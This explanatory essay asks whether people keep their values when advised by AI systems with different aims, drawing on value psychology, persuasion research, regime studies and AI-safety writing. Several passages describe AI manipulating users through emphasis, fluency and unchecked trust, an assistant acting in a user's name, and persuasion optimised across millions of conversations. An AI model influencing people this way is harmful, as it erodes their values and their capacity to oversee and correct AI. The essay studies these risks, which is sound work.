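# Do people keep their values under the influence of an AI that does not share them?

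## What does it mean to keep one's values under an AI's influence?

People now ask AI chatbots for advice about work, health, money and relationships, and advice can affect what a person wants as well as what they know. Psychologists define a value as a broad goal, such as fairness or personal success, that a person holds across situations and ranks against their other goals. Researchers in psychology and AI safety have begun to ask whether people keep their values when they talk with, rely on or take direction from an AI system whose aims differ from their own. This matters for human oversight, which is people's ability and willingness to watch, correct, restrict or switch off an AI system. People use their own values to decide whether a system needs correcting, so a system that changes those values also changes how they judge it.

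### One decision, five kinds of change

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with an ordinary case. Someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner would rather stay where they live now, and they ask a chatbot what to consider. Suppose this person is a woman who has always put the people close to her ahead of her career, and after half an hour of chat she leans towards the job. Several quite different things may have happened.

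She may have changed a belief. She had assumed that rents in the new city were too high, but the chatbot gave her figures and she now thinks she could afford a flat there. Or she may have changed an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, and now like the offer. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, note that people can have attitudes towards anything they can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism, whereas values are abstract and matter more to a person's sense of who they are. She may also have changed a moral judgement, a view of how wrong a particular act is. This morning she thought it would be a betrayal to overrule her partner, and now she might think it mildly selfish.

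The weight she gives her values can also change. After half an hour on salaries and promotion, success may count for more with her than usual, and her partner's happiness for less. Her value priorities, the relative weights she gives her values in this particular judgement, have then shifted. Her lasting ranking may be unchanged, and next week, when a sick friend needs a visit, she may weigh things as she always has. Her values themselves have changed only if she keeps putting success first, with friends and family as well as at work. This kind of lasting change is called value drift, and it is often gradual and unnoticed.

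Knowing only that she took the job, an onlooker cannot tell which of these happened. The rents alone could have decided it, without any change in her values. For the same reason, evidence that a chatbot can change people's opinions about a policy does not show that it can change their values. The lesser changes still matter, because even a shift that lasts an hour can affect whether someone signs a contract. As Rahman and colleagues explain, a person's broad ranking of values usually changes over years, but the values active at the moment of choosing best predict the choice.

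### Schwartz's circle of values

Most psychological research on values uses a theory by Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2022) describes values as the standards people use to judge actions, policies, other people and events. He adds that people are rarely aware of using them in everyday decisions, and notice their values mainly when two values they cherish conflict. The job offer involves such a conflict, but much of what people ask a chatbot does not.

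The theory began in 1992 with ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided them into nineteen, in four higher-order groups. The example sentences below come from the questionnaire they published with the refined theory.

| Higher-order value | Narrower values | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism (shared with self-enhancement) | "Excitement in life is important to him." |
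| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources, face (shared with conservation) | "Being very successful is important to him." |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, following rules, not upsetting others, humility (shared with self-transcendence) | "Obeying all the laws is important to him." |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for those close to one, being dependable, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance | "Protecting society's weak and vulnerable members is important to him." |

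Schwartz arranges the nineteen values in a circle, and most of his theory is about their order. Neighbouring values are compatible because a person can pursue both in one act. Values on opposite sides conflict, so acting on one usually means acting against the other. Somebody who defies an authority, for example, acts on both self-direction and stimulation, and against conformity. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. The circle also divides into values with a personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and values with a social focus (conservation and self-transcendence), and the woman with the job offer is choosing between a value of each kind.

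The circle also implies that influencing one value can change others. Hanel and colleagues describe experiments in which changing one type of value moved its neighbours on the circle in the same direction and its opposites in the other, while values a quarter-turn away stayed the same. If that holds for conversations with an AI, a chatbot that steadily praises ambition might make a person care less about others without ever arguing against caring for them.

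Researchers commonly measure values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is a sentence about a person and what matters to them, like the examples in the table, and respondents rate how similar that person is to themselves from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The word "values" never appears, because people may never have put their values into words but compare themselves with others all the time (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021, *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*). Nine in ten respondents finish within about eight minutes (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*).

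Someone who answers 5 to everything and someone who answers 3 to everything have the same priorities, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their raw score on each value. The adjusted score measures relative importance, so a drop does not necessarily mean that the person cares less about that value. If a woman rates caring for others at 5 on two occasions, but her average over all the items rises from 4.0 to 4.3, her adjusted score for caring drops from 1.0 to 0.7. She cares about others as much as before, but her ratings of other things have risen.

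Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the instrument on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and that the values fell around the circle in the predicted order. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the 19 values and their four groups with 9,590 people in China.

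The questionnaire has two limits that matter for studies of AI. First, Schwartz accepts that a person's priorities in a given situation may vary around their lasting ones. Answers given minutes after a chat will reflect both, so only a later measurement can show lasting change. Second, the questionnaire is poor at detecting a change in what a person thinks a value requires. Hanel and colleagues report that when people in Brazil, India and the UK thought of situations involving equality, some pictured treating all children alike, some equal pay for women and men, and others an end to racism. An AI could change which of these a person thinks of without changing how highly they rate equality.

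### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and control

Influence, the broadest term, covers any effect an AI has on what a person believes, wants or does, whether or not anybody intended it. Persuasion is influence on belief or behaviour through communication, including through reasons the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists forms such as constant nagging, guilt trips, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice.

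*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how those choices are laid out. Coercion is one form of control, which here means determining what happens regardless of what the person thinks. If an assistant with access to the woman's email turned down the job in her name, it would control the outcome without changing her mind about anything.

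How an AI influences someone is a separate question from what the influence changes. A chatbot that lied about rents would manipulate the woman but might not change her values, while an honest argument about what makes a life go well might change them permanently. People also revise their values for reasons they would stand by, so a change of values is not always a loss. Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction between the harm in the process of manipulation, which occurs even when the attempt fails, and the harm in its outcome, which depends on whether the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that harms them.

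An AI is value-misaligned for a person when its aims, or its framing of an issue, conflict with that person's values. The same assistant can therefore be misaligned for one user and not for another. A chatbot whose answers dwell on pay and promotion suits a user who ranks achievement first, but it is misaligned for the woman in the example, even if every sentence is true and it never recommends the job. Rahman and colleagues point out that answers that look balanced can still give the two sides unequal attention. This emphasis need not be planned. It might come from the training data, a company's commercial interests, or an instruction by whoever set up the chatbot.

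### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on AI influence comes from experiments with a control group, people randomly assigned to go without the treatment. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, it read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Both comparisons therefore measure what a conversation adds to reading, but not the effect of the reading itself. Preregistration means that researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that they cannot later choose an analysis because it supports their hypotheses. Persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains at a later measurement. If a shift of 8 points has shrunk to 2 points a month later, persistence at one month is 25%.

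Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results to an effect size, d. This is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, the usual spread of answers:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, d = 0.4 is a difference of 8 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the untreated group to about its 66th percentile. An effect of 0.2 would move them to the 58th percentile, and one of 0.8 to the 79th. The groups still overlap a great deal at d = 0.4, and a randomly chosen treated person scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated person only about 61% of the time.

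Raw differences can mislead when scores are on different scales. In one comparison, Rahman and colleagues found a difference of 0.429 points on a score built from six-point ratings. The standard deviation was 0.837, which makes d = 0.51, a larger effect than the 8-point shift. An average also doesn't show how many people moved or how far. A mean shift of 8 points could come from everyone moving by 8, or from one person in five moving by 40 while the rest stayed still, and those are very different results for a question about people losing their values.

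### Three ways to lose one's values in practice

A person's values can stop guiding their life without changing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting nature. Or, short of time, they might ask it to draft a public comment and send one that does not express their position. The paper counts all three as disempowering because each can lead people to act in ways they later regret.

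Such cases differ in what happens to the person's values. The values may change. The person who yields on the forest has at first shifted their priorities in one judgement, but if the new priorities last and spread to other decisions, their values have changed.

A person's values may also stay the same while the person stops consulting them. The woman with the job offer could ask the chatbot whether it would be wrong to go, and accept its answer. This is delegated judgement, in which a person lets the AI decide what is right or worth wanting without having changed their own values. Sharma and colleagues do not treat all deference as a problem, since children properly defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to hand authority to someone else. They object to deference when it leads to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really the person's own, or to actions at odds with the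 person's values.

Finally, a person may keep their values and consult them, yet be unable to act on them. False information has this effect. Someone who loves forests will support bulldozing a piece of land, without seeing any conflict with their values, if they wrongly believe it has no forest. A draft that misstates the person's position has the same effect, as does a system that has already acted in their place.

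The Portrait Values Questionnaire is designed to detect only the first of these losses. A person who lets a chatbot settle every moral question could give the same answers as five years ago, so a study that finds stable values has not shown that those values still guide decisions. Sharma and colleagues argue that the losses compound over time, because people who act on distorted beliefs or borrowed judgements end up in circumstances that reflect those distortions, and may drift away from what they care about without realising it. The woman who relocates because of a chatbot's judgement, for example, will spend her days working towards targets with colleagues, far from the partner she used to put first.

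## Why would people be expected to resist changes to their values?

Several things could help the woman with the job offer keep her values. Humans evolved to be choosy about what they accept from one another, and people who care about something usually want to go on caring about it. In surveys that follow the same adults for years, their values change slowly. Dictatorships with far more power than any chatbot have spent decades trying to change what their citizens want, but many citizens kept their own views. Whether any of this would protect her from an AI with different aims depends on why people resisted in each case.

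### People check what others tell them

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, argues that people are much harder to fool than scholars have long assumed. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed the evidence from psychology and social science. He set out the evolutionary reasoning, which he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast:

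1. Animals go on communicating only if both sender and receiver benefit on average. Receivers who lost by listening would evolve to stop, much as cave-dwelling animals lose their sight.
2. Humans have not stopped. They take in far more information from each other than any other great ape does.
3. They could have benefited from so much listening only if they could tell useful messages from harmful ones.

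Therefore, people must have mental checks that stop most harmful messages.

Mercier illustrates the first premise with gazelles that leap on the spot when wild dogs approach. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can rely on it as a sign that a chase would fail, and the signal has survived. A foetus, by contrast, has no reliable way to show its mother how much nourishment it needs. Mother and foetus release large amounts of hormones to counteract each other, without communicating anything useful.

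People check messages and their sources, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. According to Mercier, people first compare a message with what they already believe, so someone who hears that there is an elephant in the garden will doubt it at once. People can still accept a message that conflicts with their beliefs if it comes with a good enough argument or from someone they trust. Trust depends on whether the speaker knows the subject and whether they would gain by misleading the listener. For example, a poker player would not take advice to fold from an opponent, even a brother he is close to, because the brother would gain if he folded.

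In experiments, people use these checks sensibly. People who are confident in a wrong answer to a logic puzzle usually change it when someone shows them the correct reasoning. People who guess the length of the Nile and then see someone else's guess move about a third of the way towards it. They very rarely move in the opposite direction, which is known as backfire. Mercier cites two documented cases of backfire, compared with dozens or even hundreds of experiments in which people moved towards a good argument.

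The same checks would explain why mass persuasion mostly fails. People who see an advertisement or a propaganda poster cannot judge the sender's competence, suspect a conflict of interest, and get no argument long enough to change their minds. So they accept whatever fits their existing beliefs and ignore the rest. Wearing people down does not help, because tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds. In the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours. According to Mercier, hardly any converted, and those who claimed to have converted wanted the mistreatment to end.

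Mercier also reinterprets Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a scientist at Yale told volunteers to give a stranger what looked like dangerous electric shocks. The usual figure is that about 60% of volunteers went to the highest voltage, but among those who had no doubt that the shocks were real, about a quarter did. Volunteers tended to refuse orders given without reasons, and those who continued did so after the scientist had given them reasons, such as the importance of the research.

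All this is weaker evidence about values than about beliefs. Listeners need to benefit only on average, so many messages can still be harmful. In evolution, benefit means survival and reproduction, and a person who comes to care more about success and less about friends may survive and reproduce just as well. Vigilance also works best on claims. The woman can ask whether a figure for rents is plausible, but an answer with four paragraphs on salary and one on her partner may contain nothing implausible.

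Mercier acknowledges that when many people say the same thing, listeners tend to treat them as independent witnesses, even if they all got it from one source. If the woman's sister, colleague and oldest friend each asked the same chatbot about her dilemma and repeated its answer, she might mistake one system's view for the agreement of three people who know her.

People are also open to influence when they choose between nearly equal options. Mercier explains that advertisements for almost identical brands of toothpaste or soda can be profitable without anyone being gullible, since buyers lose nothing by following a small nudge. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday* accepts this but adds that responding to such minor cues makes people easier to manipulate. A person torn between two values may be in a similar position, with much more at stake. If her career and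 her partner matter almost equally to her at the time, a little extra emphasis on one could decide her choice.

### Would a helpful AI set off the checks?

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard, who works on the social side of innovation at Arizona State University, argues that vigilance might not protect people from an AI's influence. He starts from the premise that vigilant people look for reasons to doubt a message and accept it by default if they find none.

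A person who talks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, because fluent explanation takes effort. An adviser who attends patiently to someone's problem is giving up time, which suggests goodwill. A language model easily produces fluency, patience and attention, whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". The model really is fluent and helpful, but this is not the evidence of thought or goodwill that it would be in a human. Listeners are also on guard against advertisers and politicians because they can see what those people want. A chatbot has no commission to earn or election to win, although the company behind it may have its own interests.

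Mercier's explanation of why mass persuasion fails supports this objection. A chatbot often seems competent, seems to have nothing to gain, and has unlimited time to answer objections. Chatbots therefore mostly avoid the obstacles that make propaganda posters fail, so the posters' poor record is weak evidence about how well chatbots persuade.

Maynard's evidence is indirect. Psychologists have found that people judge fluent statements to be truer even when they know better, and that warning them does not remove the effect. Researchers studying how companies train chatbots have found that human raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. Maynard also cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, but he accepts that people who think less critically may use AI more. When he wrote the paper, nobody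 had directly tested whether AI bypasses vigilance, and he says his framework suggests hypotheses but does not confirm them.

He also expects people to stay on guard when they have been warned that the system could mislead them, know that the decision is important, have caught the system in repeated errors, know the subject well, or are comparing its answers with other sources. The woman deciding whether to leave her city knows that her decision is important. People can also learn to be suspicious, as they did with advertising over the twentieth century.

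But learning of that kind may protect people's factual beliefs better than their values. Maynard speculates that an expert programmer could catch every mistake in an AI's code and still not notice how the AI had framed the problem. Similarly, a user who has learned to look for invented figures would have no particular reason to notice that every answer discussed money first.

### The pill that would make someone want to kill

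A second argument does not depend on people's skill at judging messages. Suppose that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it, because he knows that he would kill if he took it, and at present he wants nobody to die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has used the example to argue that a sufficiently advanced AI would protect its own goals. The reasoning applies to people too:

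1. A person chooses between possible futures by the values they hold now.
2. If their values changed, their future self would act on the new values, and the results would usually be worse by the old ones.
3. A person avoids what they expect to make things worse, unless it brings something they care about more.

Therefore, a person will usually refuse anything that they expect to change their values.

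People do sometimes choose experiences they know will change them. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on value change and reports that values shift when people go to university, emigrate or become parents. Someone who wants to be a devoted parent may look forward to caring less about their career. The argument therefore predicts that people will refuse changes that look bad by their present values but may welcome others.

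It also covers only the changes that people foresee. Suppose that taking the pill brings a benefit B, that the person thinks it has a probability p of changing their values, and that such a change would cost them C by their present values. They will accept the pill if

B > p × C

Gandhi refuses because p is 1 and C is enormous. Someone who asks a chatbot to help plan a move expects useful advice and does not think the conversation might change what they care about. For them p is practically zero, so they go ahead however large C is. This is probably the normal case, given Schwartz's observation that people rarely notice their values in everyday decisions.

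The argument can fail when a person's values change in small steps, even if the person sees each step coming. In a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, Gandhi is offered a million dollars for every pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. The first pill looks like a good bargain, since he would remain almost as peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might decide in advance to stop after five, but by the sixth he minds killing slightly less than when he made the plan, so he may keep going. If each pill removes 1% of his remaining reluctance, 69 pills remove half of it, a change the original Gandhi would have refused if offered it all at once.

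A person could guard against this by comparing their present values with those they held at the start. They would need a diary or a friend with a good memory, because their own memory may be unreliable. Russo and colleagues describe a theory that people vividly remember events that fit their values and rearrange their memories of events that don't. If that theory is right, someone whose values had drifted might sincerely remember having always held the new ones.

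### How much adults' values change in ordinary life

Researchers can also measure how much people's values change. If years of new jobs, quarrels, advertisements and bad news barely alter what people care about, an afternoon with a chatbot seems unlikely to.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and measured nine of their values seven times. It correlated the order in which each person ranked the values at the beginning with the order at the end. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

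| Generation | People | Average age in 2008 | Average correlation over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1925–1945 | 285 | 68 | 0.62 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 865 | 54 | 0.64 |
| Born 1965–1979 | 343 | 37 | 0.56 |
| Born 1980–1992 | 106 | 21 | 0.48 |
| Everyone | 1,599 | 50 | 0.61 |

Participants varied widely around the average, with a quarter below 0.47. Some of that spread is noise, since people answer the same questionnaire a little differently each time. Leijen and colleagues also checked, for each value separately, whether the people who rated it highest at one time still did so later. The average correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Most of the apparent change had therefore appeared within the first year, which suggests that much of it was noise and that real change was slow.

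The youngest group changed most. Over the twelve years they came to put more weight on security, independence and the welfare of others, and less on excitement and power. Pleasure, achievement and conformity kept their average importance in every generation. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found a similar pattern in long-running German surveys, where values kept developing in adulthood but more slowly than earlier in life. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, compared the answers of 2,875 Australian adults two years apart and found that values that mattered more to people tended to be more stable.

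The Dutch figures may overstate stability a little, because they include only people who completed all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who had answered the first. More importantly, slow change in ordinary life does not show that people would resist steady pressure in one direction. Their values might be stable because they defend them, or because the influences they meet pull in different directions and largely cancel out. The last Dutch survey took place in 2020, before chatbots were in common use, so the data cannot show how regularly talking to a system that always favors the same values affects people's own.

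### Experiments that tried to move values

Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. None of the experiments used an AI. The values people reported generally changed, and in the articles that gave effect sizes, the effects were small to medium on average.

The clearest lasting result comes from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), in which students spent half an hour on a series of exercises. They read evidence that caring about others is good for people and more common than most of them realise, went through a checklist of everyday helpful acts, and wrote about a time when they had helped somebody. They then wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that helping others is important. A control group did similar exercises about personality. In one experiment with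 36 students, those in the first group rated caring for others higher afterwards (d = 0.53). In another, with 58 students, the researchers waited four weeks before measuring again and still found an effect (d = 0.43). Because the two figures come from different students, they don't show how much of the initial effect lasted, but an effect of that size four weeks after a single session is hard to reconcile with the idea that values are fixed.

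Participants in other experiments did much less. In one, 179 students in China looked at ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised values with a personal focus (d = 0.40), and the Chinese pictures raised values with a social focus (d = 0.43). The pictures contained no argument for a vigilant student to reject, and probably none of the students foresaw an effect on their values, so neither of the first two arguments gives a reason to expect resistance here.

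A widely shared value may even be easier to attack than an opinion. The social psychologist Gregory Maio and his colleagues suggest that people absorb values such as equality from those around them, seldom hear anyone challenge them, and so never work out reasons for holding them, whereas they get plenty of practice defending their opinions on disputed policies. In two American experiments, students who read a message attacking equality then rated equality less favourably than students who had read something else. In British experiments, students who thought about the reasons for or against equality before reading an attack on it rated equality higher than a control group did (d = 0.57). People may therefore be strongly committed to a value but poorly prepared to defend it.

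These results should be read with caution because most participants were undergraduates and researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished. In most of the experiments, researchers tried to strengthen concern for others, a change many students would welcome. The pill argument predicts little resistance to welcome changes, so these successes do not show that an experimenter could make students more selfish. Rahman and colleagues add that each experiment was designed to change particular values, so the results do not show how an ordinary conversation affects people's values when nobody is trying to change them.

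It is also unclear how long the changes last. Apart from the four-week result, Russo and colleagues found only one experiment with a long follow-up. Japanese participants in that study rated their values as more important after imagining how they would feel if they fulfilled each one. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order, and Japanese politics at the time may partly explain even that. Most of the other experiments measured values within minutes or days, too soon to show a lasting change.

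Russo and colleagues conclude that lasting change probably takes gradual, repeated exposure in daily life, which a laboratory session cannot provide. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice several times a week for years would get that kind of exposure. The modest results of one-off experiments suggest that a single conversation is unlikely to change anyone's values much, but they are weak evidence that people would keep their values through long use of an AI.

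### What decades under a regime did to people

Totalitarian governments spent years pressuring people to change their values, using their control over schools, newspapers and careers. If people kept their values even then, they should be able to keep them when talking to a chatbot they can switch off.

Some of what looked like conversion under these governments was pretence. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure (*Private Truths, Public Lies*, 1995). A shopkeeper puts the party's slogan in his window to avoid trouble, and his neighbours, who have done the same, conclude that he means it. Because everyone hides their views, nobody knows how many others share them. Kuran argues that this is why almost everyone, including opponents of communist rule, was surprised when it collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989.

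Mercier gives the more extreme example of a North Korean official who announced that Kim Jong Un could teleport. He doubts that such statements express real belief. Ordinary praise does not prove loyalty when every courtier flatters the dictator, so ambitious courtiers say things that make them look ridiculous to everyone else. But Kuran thinks private views may eventually change too, because children may grow up without ever hearing an objection that nobody voices in public.

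Surveys taken after a regime has gone avoid much of this problem, because people no longer have to please it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans after reunification in 1990. East Germans, who had lived under communism for up to 45 years, favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even allowing for their economic interests. The difference was especially large among older East Germans, who had lived under the system longest. Alesina and Fuchs-Schuendeln calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East Germans still favoured redistribution more, and the two sides were converging more slowly than before.

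Views about what a government should provide are attitudes, but these are closely related to values such as equality and security. Their cause is uncertain. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from NBER, the American economics institute that published the study, gives indoctrination in schools as one possibility. People may also have grown used to a state that did a great deal for them, in which case living under communism changed them more than anything the party told them.

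Evidence about schooling is better for the Nazi period. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. It classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. About 10% of people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 years old when the war ended, met that definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. Milder hostility was also more common in this group, which averaged about 0.35 points higher than other respondents' average of 3.15 on a broader scale from 1 to 7.

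The share of committed anti-Semites also varied by district, from just over 2% of respondents in the third of districts where anti-Semitic parties had done worst before 1914 to almost 8% in the third where they had done best. Growing up under the Nazis had its greatest effect in the places with the longest record of prejudice. Voigtländer and Voth think schools probably accounted for most of the effect of growing up under the Nazis, and they found much less evidence that radio or the strength of the local party organisation mattered.

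These results give some support to both sides. Nine in ten people who grew up under intense racial propaganda were not committed anti-Semites in old age, which fits Mercier's view, as UnHerd reports it, that most people were not taken in by the Nazis. Propaganda also worked best where people already agreed with it, as his account of vigilance would predict. But the surveys took place more than fifty years after the regime fell, when these people had spent most of their lives in a society that condemned what their schools had taught. The 10% includes only those whose anti-Semitism had lasted through those decades, and some others may have hidden their views from the interviewer.

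In the two German cases, Nazi rule had its clearest effect on people who were children at the time, while communism had its largest effect on the old. The length of exposure may explain the difference. Nazi rule lasted twelve years, which is most of a childhood but only a small part of an adult's life. An East German born in 1930 was 15 when the Soviet occupation began and about 60 at reunification. Adults can evidently change too if they live under a system for long enough. Deaths in the war complicate the comparison. Voigtländer and Voth found no increase in committed anti-Semitism among men born in the 1920s, and they suspect that many of the most fanatical had been killed.

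Chatbot users are better protected than people under dictatorships in some ways and worse protected in others. A chatbot normally cannot punish anyone, and a user who disagrees can argue, close the window or ask a rival system, and will hear other opinions at work and at home. People under dictatorships had few of these protections, but fear made it plain who was trying to change their values and to what end, so an East German who recited a slogan knew that it was the party's. Someone who chats with a friendly assistant gets no such warning. They also have no reason to pretend, so if their answers about what matters in life shifted over several years, preference falsification would be a poor explanation.

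The regimes also addressed everyone in the same words, and few citizens could safely argue back. A chatbot talks with each person about their own circumstances, and Mercier's experiments suggest that people change their minds most readily when they can exchange arguments.

Finally, chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years, a third as long as the Nazis were in power. In Germany, the Nazis' influence was clearest among people who had gone to school under them, and in the Netherlands, the values of people in their teens and twenties were the least settled. The first children to start school with chatbots available are still in primary school.

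## How could an AI get past that resistance?

People's ways of checking what they are told evolved among other people, and people form their values in situations common in human life. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued that AI could take people far outside those conditions. He worried about well-meaning systems as well as hostile ones.

### Cases that human judgement never met

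A program trained to label photographs may be almost perfect on ordinary pictures, yet mislabel a bus as an ostrich after someone alters the image in ways no human would notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The program may also fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Dai sees no reason why human value judgements should be free of these problems, since they also developed from a limited range of cases.

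He asks what someone should do if a computer game turned out to have evolved creatures that seem sentient. May they switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, if they never mean to run it again? What if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Few people have settled answers. They can't be safe by just leaving the game on either, because the computer might do more good if it were used for something else.

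An AI that sincerely tried to help could lead people into many such cases. Dai worries that it might give them new powers faster than their moral ideas could develop, or entertainment that part of the mind can't resist. If it searched for whatever a person likes most, it might find things that trigger the feeling of liking but do the person no good, much as an attacker can find an image that a classifier wrongly labels "ostrich". If a user asked for a moral argument, it might write one that was extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expects AI to speed up technology more than people's understanding of how to handle it.

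Other researchers replied that people should be able to recognize unfamiliar situations, and that explicit reasoning has worked in settings very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same way, as when someone reasons their way to a conclusion they already wanted. He doubts that this check would stop a system that was searching hard for a way past it.

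Another critic asked by what standard a person's values could be mistaken. Dai has no formal answer, but he points out that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child in familiar situations, or can defend with good reasons, seems more truly theirs than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. He thinks snap answers about very strange cases are closer to the second kind.

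This argument from analogy gives a reason to expect weak points in human judgement, but not to think they are common or that a conversation could reach them. It also applies less to the woman with the job offer than it would to someone deciding what they owe to a digital companion, because people have been choosing between work and love for a long time.

### Why simple goals are easier to defend

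Dai's second worry is deliberate attack. If many people and companies have capable AIs, each could gain by using its own to change what other people want. Suppose the firm offering the woman a job uses an AI to win her over. Persuading candidates is an easy task for that AI to learn, because the firm can check whether she signed and the AI can adjust its approach for the next candidate. Her own assistant would have to decide which of the firm's messages were manipulative and which she would want to see. A message telling her that people who turn down such jobs often regret it might be either. She could block every outside message, but she would then miss those that might improve her judgement.

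Someone with a single, simple goal does not have this problem. Dai's examples include people who want only to make the universe as complex as possible, or to increase the glory of their god. They see no need for further moral development, so they can tell their AI to block anything that might change their minds, and by their own standards they lose nothing. The same is true of an AI with a simple goal, which is like a Gandhi who refuses every pill. Most people would accept some of the pills, because they hold many values, are unsure how to rank them, and want to hear arguments that might show them they were wrong. They therefore have to consider arguments and separate the good ones from the manipulative ones, which gives an attacker an opening. Telling them apart is hardest when manipulation depends on emphasis, since people don't agree on how much attention a fair adviser would give to salary.

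### How persuasive would an AI have to be?

In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes tried to say what dangerous persuasion would look like. Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, drew heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. She described three systems, each of which would work on about half of its users.

The most powerful of the three systems Barnes considered would talk to someone who had been warned that it might lie and show them fake videos, and the person would still trust it above all other sources for the next few days. The second is a companion that, after some months, would influence a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. Whoever controlled it would choose which opinions it promoted. The third is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also trust it on questions they can't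 check and let it filter their news. Barnes gave the first a 15% chance, and each of the others a 30% chance, of becoming possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given about $100 million of dedicated work. She called the numbers "very made-up".

The assistant is closest to the woman's case. A chatbot that has been right about train times and tenancy law for a year has earned her trust on those subjects. She may extend that trust to its answer about whether she would regret staying, where she cannot check whether it is right.

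Barnes thinks an AI could persuade people without superhuman skill, because persuasion today is limited mostly by the time that people have for each other. A husband or wife, who has years, probably has far more effect on someone than a canvasser who has a few minutes. An AI could spend hours a week with everybody. A shift from one conversation might fade within a month, but the AI could renew it for as long as the person trusted it enough to keep coming back before then. It would therefore be less reassuring than it looks if an effect faded in an experiment.

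She also calculated that a company paying people $20 an hour could get 30 million ten-minute conversations as practice data for only $100 million, with people reporting their opinions after each one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, argued in 2020 that even a slight advantage over human persuaders would matter. He did not expect a sudden leap, and he thought that people's defences would improve too. In his example, a campaign's messages spread 10% better than its rivals'. If that advantage held each time people passed the messages on, they would be about 2.6 times as common as the rivals' after ten rounds, and almost 11 times as common after 25. Human propagandists rarely find out quickly what worked, whereas an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. Kokotajlo put a 5% chance on this problem being more important than AI alignment,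 which means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

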